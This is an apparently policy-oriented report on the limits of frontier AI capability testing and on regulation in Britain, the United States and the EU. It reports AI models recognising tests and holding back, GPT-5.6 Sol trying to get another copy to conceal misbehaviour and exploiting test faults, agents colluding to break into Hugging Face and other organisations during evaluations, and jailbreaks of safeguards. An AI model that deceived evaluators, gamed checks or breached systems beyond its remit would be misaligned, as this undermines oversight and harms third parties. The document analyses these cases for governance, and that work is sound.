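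### How long does a result last?

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and that AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the task length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. A threshold meant to catch only exceptional models could cover ordinary ones by the time it took effect.

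The AISI estimates also rest on few hard tasks. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To keep scores comparable, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On the cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that point. If a rule fixes the token budget, the test is repeatable and fair between companies, but it understates what an attacker with more money could do. Leaving the budget open is more realistic, but then the score depends on how much the tester spends.

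Forecasters have also struggled to keep up with AI progress. One forecaster's essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a median guess that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. By February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September, puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes on tasks it must solve without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that horizons on such tasks could exceed seven minutes by 2028. The model also nearly exhausted their tests.

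Evidence written for governments also goes out of date quickly. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* announced an extra update to the International AI Safety Report because yearly publication was too slow. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models before Hong and colleagues' trial ended, and the results were published about six months after that. Restrictions on a leading model also become less effective as freely downloadable models catch up. AISI estimated that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind leading ones in cyber abilities for most of 2025, and it has since measured a shorter gap.

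A numerical threshold written into the statute is therefore likely to become outdated. Thresholds remain an option, since a regulator could update them between laws.

### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road. An AI model could create the same problem without anyone programming it to. Test settings often look artificial, and a model that detects this may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse on a dangerous task than it could.

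METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were so visible, because this suggested OpenAI would catch worse ones. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that testers can't settle the question in an ordinary pre-release evaluation because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

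A clean test result is less reassuring if dangerous models can recognise the test and hold back. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 5%. If half of the dangerous models the test would have caught do this, it catches only 40%, and a clean result leaves a 13% chance of danger. An alarm is as trustworthy as before, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

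Testers have some defences, such as making the setting more realistic and reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR had access to this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and credited OpenAI with not training the model to make its reasoning look good, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. The reasoning's value as a safeguard depends on the developer continuing to avoid such training.

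### Failure proves less than success

The same asymmetry holds for a model that never notices the test. Testers can confirm from the record that a model completed a simulated attack, but if it fails, they learn only that it failed with those instructions, tools and budget. AISI's wording reflects this. It called Mythos Preview "at least capable" of attacking weakly defended networks. When the model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, AISI did not conclude that it was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part. In later AISI tests, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

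Tests can also miss a dangerous ability by chance. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. A criminal who made 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success. They can automate 300 short tasks, but not 300 long simulated attacks, let alone 300 eight-week laboratory trials.

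Positive findings can also be wrong. A model may have seen the answers in training or exploited a fault in the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and success in a simulation may not carry over to real targets. Testers can investigate each of these problems by examining the successful attempt, but they have no such record for an ability that never appeared.

A rule that restricts a model after a confirmed positive finding therefore rests on firmer evidence than one that permits release after a pass, because current tests are bad at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Permitting release after a pass could also turn a weak negative result into an official assurance of safety, which a developer might use in court or in its advertising. Under both kinds of rule, a developer that runs its own tests benefits from testing half-heartedly, because poor instructions and small budgets make dangerous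 abilities harder to find.

Legislators could reduce these problems without giving up approval. They could set the threshold well below the dangerous level, specify a minimum effort, let outsiders do the testing, and make a pass expire when the developer changes the model or better methods appear. They could also refuse to treat a pass as a defence if harm occurs. Each of these steps makes approval more expensive, and a wide safety margin would hold back some harmless models.

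### Tests that did harm

Testing can create the danger that it is meant to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and they seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the evaluation scored them.

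Anthropic disclosed its own failures at the end of that month. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are also evidence, since they showed models attacking real systems outside a simulation, but no regulator should want to collect evidence that way. More realistic tests usually give a model more tools, more freedom and more connections to other systems, and testers often switch off safeguards to see its full ability. These steps can make results more valid, but they can also make accidents more likely. Poor containment also deprived outsiders of some of their chance to learn about Anthropic's models, because the company stopped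 external cyber evaluations for a time (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A law that compels testing should set standards for isolation and supervision and specify who pays if a test harms a third party.

### What can imperfect tests support?

Most of these weaknesses matter less if the law requires a developer to test a model and report the results but attaches no automatic penalty to the score. Nobody would have to decide in advance which of the three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol was correct, because the company could report all three, explain how it scored cheating, and say why it still considered the model safe to release.

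Casper and colleagues defend process rules on similar grounds, and the evidence from 2026 strengthens their case. Many of the problems came to light because someone published details of the method. Readers can judge the biology trial because Hong and colleagues gave its detection rate, and they can judge AISI's estimates because it disclosed its token limit and its six long tasks. A statement that a model had passed would have left out these details. A reporting duty should therefore cover the number of attempts, the budget, the tools, the handling of cheating and any signs that the model recognised the test.

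The duty would still need competent people to carry it out. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, including human checks for cheating, and says it can't promise to cover every important model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also examined how prepared 24 countries were, and found most relatively strong on institutions but weaker on technical evaluation and checking compliance. A government without enough skilled staff could end up filing reports that nobody can question.

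### Is release too late?

Even a good test before release may come too late, since someone could steal the model first, as Carpenter and Ezell warned. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) adds that a model can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. CFG wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

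The 2026 incidents strengthen the first part of this argument, because Anthropic's breaches involved an internal model as well as named ones. Companies also use unreleased models in their own work. In autumn 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw test scores for three internal models that were higher than those of any publicly available model. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. A law that applied only at release would cover none of this activity.

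Regulation that applies before development cannot rely on capability tests, because the model does not exist yet. Regulators would have to rely on training compute or on predictions, and recent predictions have been poor. It is more practical for developers to run some tests earlier, at set points during training and again before their own staff use the model widely.

Earlier tests would still run into disputes over thresholds. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI sped up research enough to achieve two years of progress in one, and in August it said its models had not reached that threshold. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, with a range extending well to either side. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Yet if AI caused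 only 80% of a doubling, it would have sped up research by roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times, slightly below the threshold on a strict reading. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report.

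## What has voluntary testing achieved in Britain and the United States?

A government that tests models by agreement depends on developers, much as outsiders depended on Anthropic to decide how much of its reasoning they could read. Britain and the United States have both set up public bodies to test frontier models, but neither has passed a national law requiring developers to take part. Their record since 2023 is the closest thing to a real trial of evaluating frontier AI before regulating it.

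### An institute before a law

In October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and he announced an institute that would study the models first. If the reason to wait was a lack of understanding, that reason should have weakened as the institute learned more.

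The institute, AISI, started work that November without any legal powers. Developers had agreed at Bletchley to let it test their new models, but by May 2024 MPs had heard that some were not doing so. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* urged the next government to name any developer that refused and to publish the developer's reasons. The committee still supported Britain's decision to leave AI to existing sector regulators, but it wanted ministers to be ready to legislate if those regulators turned out to need more powers.

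Access then improved. Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and by October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence: Testing*, a written answer to Parliament. He gave the same figure of "over 30" in April 2026, so we can infer little from it about the pace of testing.

The public still could not tell which companies were keeping the Bletchley promise. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government did not give a running commentary on such matters. This secrecy removes the pressure that the 2024 committee hoped to create by naming companies that refused, though it may make companies more willing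 to cooperate.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes peers' frustration in September 2026 that the bill had not appeared under Keir Starmer and showed no sign of appearing under his successor, Andy Burnham. The Guardian reported that month that plans for a law on testing before release had lapsed. A backbench MP, Alex Sobel, had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

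### The reasons for waiting changed

In August 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, Narayan told Reuters that Britain might legislate after all. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that he would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. He did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. But he did not say what finding, incident or refusal would lead the government to introduce a bill.

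By October he was giving different reasons. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had already "effectively banned superintelligence", because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build such a system and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He therefore saw no point in a bill "for the sake of doing a bill".

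The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the position in English law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed books or pictures risks a lawsuit from their owners, which is different from a ban on training. The argument also concerns only models trained in Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI in the British courts for copying its pictures, but dropped the claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. British copyright law on training does not prevent a model trained in California from being sold to British customers, and AISI mostly tests such models.

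Research could remove Sunak's reason for waiting, but neither of the reasons Narayan gave in October depends on how well people understand the models. Testing could not tell ministers whether Britain has enough data centres or change what copyright law allows, so the government was no longer waiting for the research.

### What the tests produced

The clearest gain is that the British government now has its own AI experts. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's technical staff at more than 100, many of whom took a pay cut to leave companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, and the column calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing leading models. A government cannot hire such people in the month after a disaster. If Britain does legislate, it will have officials who can spot what a developer has left out of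 a safety report.

The cyber tests and laboratory findings that help outsiders judge the latest models also came largely from AISI's access to them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Developers have less reason than AISI to publicise such behaviour.

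Fixes before release are harder to count because most of the advice is private. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, says that AISI assesses companies' safeguards and suggests improvements. One public measure is the time AISI's staff need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. That is progress, but AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies. It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to AISI, because companies have their own reasons to block jailbreaks and nobody has a comparable set of models that AISI did not work on.

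Less of this knowledge reached Parliament than one might expect. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI. In a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the institute had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI's staff also work under strict non-disclosure agreements. De Zoete did write to the committee in September about which models AISI could test. But if the purpose of evaluating AI before regulating it is to help legislators, they should not have to chase AISI for a meeting.

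### How AISI lost access to the newest models

In the August interview, Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, but within weeks this was no longer true.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave it only to approved partners. AISI was not among them. This was the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told Byrne's committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

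On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched several more models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The companies did not comment.

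According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the American explanation was that officials wanted to examine each model and secure the government's own systems before any partner country received it. A senior official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Press reports differ on whether the policy also explains the loss of Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to withhold it, which is plausible given the official's statement, while the Bloomberg report says that Anthropic gave no explanation.

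There is a good argument for the American policy. A model that finds weaknesses in software will find them in government software too, and a few weeks' notice lets officials repair the worst ones. But if the American review takes up most of the time between the end of training and the launch, AISI gets the model too late for its advice to change anything before release. Both reviews can be finished before launch if the developer allows enough time, and the test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that this sometimes happens.

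The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Narayan, according to a Telegraph report that LBC cites. Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name them all, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan conceded that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

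The interruption was short and may have done little harm, but it was easy to foresee. In July, after the United States had temporarily stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models, MPs warned in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology. AISI had always needed the developer's consent for access. It now plainly needed the American government's consent too, and neither had any legal duty to give it.

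### Ten gaps

Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee praised AISI but said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The third of these matters most. Even with perfect access, AISI could only advise. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each judges its own models against its own threshold. If AISI thought a model too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, the developer could release it anyway.

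The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the remedies, and the table shows them alongside the current position.

| Gap | Present position | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | Ministers set limits, using AISI's evidence |
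| Access to models; independent checks of safety claims | Developers admit testers by agreement | Developers must support their claims and give evaluators meaningful access |
| Training, internal use and containment | Companies decide | Safeguards apply during development, and a regulator can pause high-risk training and tests |
| Safety evidence before release | Companies judge their own models | Mandatory assessments with independent scrutiny, repeated after major changes |
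| Incident reports | Reporting is fragmented | Developers must report incidents and near misses |
| Power to stop a model | No regulator has one for frontier models | A regulator can delay, prohibit or suspend a service |
| Releases that nobody can reverse | Some models are beyond recall once people copy them | Stronger safeguards before release |
| Liability and redress | Responsibility is unclear | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and routes to redress |
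| Whistleblowers | Contracts and money discourage staff from speaking | Protected channels and effective protection |

The committee argues that ministers should put these remedies into an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce the act. AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would make companies comply. Ministers, whom voters can remove, would take over from developers the final decision about how much risk the public should bear.

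Others had reached similar conclusions earlier in the year. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, called for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they cause harm. It complained that AISI's work was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that British regulators could neither require a test before release nor prevent a dangerous release, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. The joint committee's proposals are broader than the Commons committee's and would ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques.

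A common worry about compulsory testing is that companies could become less candid with officials, even if they hand over more documents. A company may show its unfinished safeguards to a friendly institute but give a regulator only what the law demands. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator should help it preserve some trust, but not all, because companies would know that the regulator could end up using whatever AISI learned as evidence. The two bodies would also compete for the same few experts.

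The committee makes its economic case less carefully. It argues that businesses will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure is the top of a wide range and covers the effect of AI as a whole. It does not measure how much of the gain depends on a safety law, or what the law would cost.

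### Would a law have kept AISI's access?

If the committee's bill had been in force in September 2026, a developer that withheld its model from AISI because testing was a nuisance would have broken the law, and the regulator could have kept the model off the British market until the developer complied. This would have solved the problem MPs raised in 2024, when companies' reluctance was the obstacle.

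In September 2026 the obstacle was a foreign government. A British statute would have forced Anthropic to choose between obeying it and complying with a request from the White House. If the White House had backed the request with export restrictions, as it had done with other models in June, obeying the British law might have been illegal in the United States. Anthropic's easiest option would have been to withhold the model from British customers. Mythos 5.1 was already available only to American organisations, so a regulator would have had no British launch to delay.

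A duty to give access would therefore work best for ordinary commercial models, because developers want British customers. It would be least effective for the most dangerous models, which developers and the American government are most likely to keep in the United States. Britain would still be exposed to those models, since a criminal or a runaway agent can attack British computers from anywhere.

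The power to pause training has a similar limit. The committee notes that most leading models come from companies headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If Narayan is right that Britain lacks the infrastructure for the largest training runs, a British regulator would have few to pause.

These limits partly explain why the committee also wants an international convention and cooperation on access to models. They do not weaken the case for the rest of the list, because a British law could require reports of incidents that affect British users, protect staff who work in London and stop the sale of an unsafe service in Britain even if the White House objected.

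### American agreements without an American law

The United States took a similar path with far less money. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as memoranda of understanding with no legal force, which gave officials access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration reorganised the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which made further agreements with developers in May 2026.

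By then the White House was considering a more formal review of new models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes a plan for a working group of officials and industry executives to design the review, which might be placed under the intelligence agencies. The review would not necessarily have stopped any release. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that companies should not help design the body that reviews them.

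Her second objection is stronger than her first. Advance notice can help even a government that cannot block a model, because officials can use the time to repair their own systems. The White House later gave this reason for wanting to see models before Britain did. But a hospital or small business outside the government may get no warning.

President Trump signed the resulting executive order on 2 June 2026. It provided for classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities and voluntary access to new models for up to 30 days, but created no mandatory licence. On 4 August, leaders of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were due at the White House to discuss safeguards that were expected to remain voluntary. The White House announced an evaluation framework that month but, the AI Safety Newsletter reported, did not publish it. It is reasonable to classify the details of a hacking test, but harder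 to justify classifying the consequences of a bad result.

### Compulsion through export law

The same government acted forcefully when it wanted to. In June it used export controls to temporarily restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both models. The voluntary testing system played no formal part.

This episode shows that a country without an AI law can still restrict developers. Anthropic needed no licence and faced no statutory test, yet it could not offer its products to foreigners. This should worry developers who oppose binding rules because they want predictability. A statute can at least set out in advance what would lead to a restriction, how long it can last and how a company can appeal. The federal evaluation framework was not announced until August, so in June Anthropic could not have learned from it where the limit was.

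An export restriction is also a poor tool for making a model safer. It controls who may receive a product, but it does not require the developer to test the product, repair it or report what goes wrong. Americans could misuse a model as easily as foreigners could. The restriction may have protected some secrets or given defenders more time, but it did not resolve the ordinary questions of safety.

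### An accord that nobody can enforce

On 29 September, a week after the report about AISI's access, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

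The accord goes further than the 2024 agreements in one respect, in that an auditor examines how a company behaves as well as what its model can do. But it gives the government no legal remedy if a company picks a lenient auditor, ignores a critical one or withdraws. The main penalty is embarrassment, which works only if the public learns what the auditor found.

By then, some companies were asking for more than the government wanted to impose. The Mint column reports that OpenAI wanted to report its models' misbehaviour to the federal government and said it would propose a mechanism. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for legislation that included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Such requests are partly self-interested, because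 a company that already does these things would gain from a law that made its rivals do them too. They still weaken the claim that reporting and testing duties would be too burdensome for leading developers.

The American testing body remained small. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, from late November, gives it another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. The United States has therefore spent little on civilian testers despite having the most legal power over frontier developers, while Britain has little power over the developers its better-funded testers evaluate. The intelligence agencies may have more expertise, but the public can't draw on it.

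### Did testing lead to law?

The British government has at times answered calls for a law by pointing to voluntary testing. When an MP asked in October 2025 what effect mandatory testing would have on public risk, Narayan began his reply with the voluntary work that AISI was already doing. In August 2026 he described Britain's access to models as nearly unique, which made legislation look unnecessary as long as that access lasted.

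Ministers also wanted to attract AI investment and stay on good terms with Washington, and they might have put off a bill for those reasons alone, so it doesn't follow that AISI prevented a law. The same doubt applies to the acid rain programme. AISI made waiting easier to defend, but it also made the government better prepared to act.

AISI's findings did change what the prime minister said. On 30 November Burnham read to a committee of senior MPs from a letter AISI had sent him that weekend. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that the institute, though highly uncertain, concluded that AI may outpace people's ability to supervise it if development continues as it is. Burnham called the moment a "tipping point". He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and said that the National Cyber Security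 Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham responded mainly with diplomacy. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would use Britain's year leading the G20, the group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027. He wants developers to disclose risks and report incidents promptly, and independent experts to check how developers manage those risks. Both measures would address gaps similar to those the Commons committee listed. But the committee had warned twelve days earlier that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

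That warning looks sound, because the compact needs American support and Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Even if the summit succeeds, the agreement will come four years after AISI was founded, and countries will then have to implement it. AISI plans to publish proposed technical standards for the negotiations, and these would also be useful to a domestic regulator.

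British legislators have so far learned more about institutions than about models from voluntary testing. Few of the committee's ten gaps depend on a particular test score. By watching the voluntary system operate, MPs learned that access can disappear, that companies apply different thresholds, and that nobody has to act on AISI's advice. These lessons informed the proposed law. But the lack of a power to compel access was apparent by May 2024, and discovering it did not require two and a half more years of testing.

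American testing has had even less visible influence on law. The government kept its evaluation framework private, relied on export controls for its strongest intervention, and chose an unenforceable accord in September. Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, but the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have influenced them more than any result from CAISI.

Neither government had said beforehand what would end the voluntary period. Britain's loss of access in September was an obvious reason to end it there, since Narayan had said a month earlier that he would consider regulation if the arrangements stopped protecting the public. Instead, he lobbied Washington and got the access back, but Britain still had no legal right to it.

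## What happened where binding rules came before settled tests?

While Britain was lobbying Washington to regain its access, the European Union already had the legal power to demand documents from the same developers. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before anyone had settled how to test frontier models, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. These legislators faced the difficulty Sunak had given as his reason for waiting. They mostly responded by requiring developers to test their models and explain themselves, without specifying what results would be acceptable.

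### Duties that leave the method open

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, or AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules but not the rules for models.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate other models as having it.

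activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the wording of these duties. Providers must evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must attack it themselves to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft.

The phrase "state of the art" goes out of date more slowly than a number would. A developer that relied on 2024's tests in 2026 would be in breach even if the law hadn't changed. But a company can't tell from the phrase how much testing is enough, and a regulator can't prove a breach with a score alone.

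### How the Code of Practice filled the gap

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to make the duties more concrete, with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before the duties began. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that follows the chapter writes a safety framework and then examines a set list of dangers, which includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines levels of risk for each danger and decides which it will accept. It tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit. The code also sets deadlines for "without undue delay", giving a developer two days to report a serious disruption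 of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report some other harms.

The code settles much of the procedure but still leaves the most important judgement, how much risk to accept, to the developer. The developer has to give the AI Office its reasons.

Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Under *Article 55*(2), a provider that follows neither the code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing does not automatically protect a company either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that codes do not create a legal presumption of compliance. This is a sensible way to handle unsettled tests, because a company with a better method can use it but must explain why it is adequate.

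### A year of duties without penalties

The duties on models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, recalls a "very cooperative" approach during that year (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The EU had a law that year but, like the UK, still depended on what companies would agree to. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes the Commission negotiating for access to new models, with OpenAI coming forward while talks with Anthropic were more difficult. Anthropic did offer its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

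Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models itself and demand corrections, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. In serious cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The recall power takes the Act beyond process rules, but legislators did not name the capability that would justify using it.

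### The first months of enforcement

The Commission began by sending companies requests for information. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late.

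Mondaq describes two sets of questions. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. A provider that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine.

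By then OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and raised the possibility of a recall (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). This was late, since the power to evaluate models had already taken effect.

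In the autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts some research, and the break-ins happened during internal testing, so to bring a case the Commission may have to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that testing.

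Even the procedure for fines was unfinished. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer could replace its leading model many times before a case ended.

### Why the high-risk rules slipped

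The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Missing standards were a real cause. European standards bodies were supposed to turn the Act's broad requirements into technical instructions, and a company that followed the instructions could presume that it complied. In April 2025 the bodies expected to finish in 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). A commentary in the newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the search for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements that no existing international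 standard covered.
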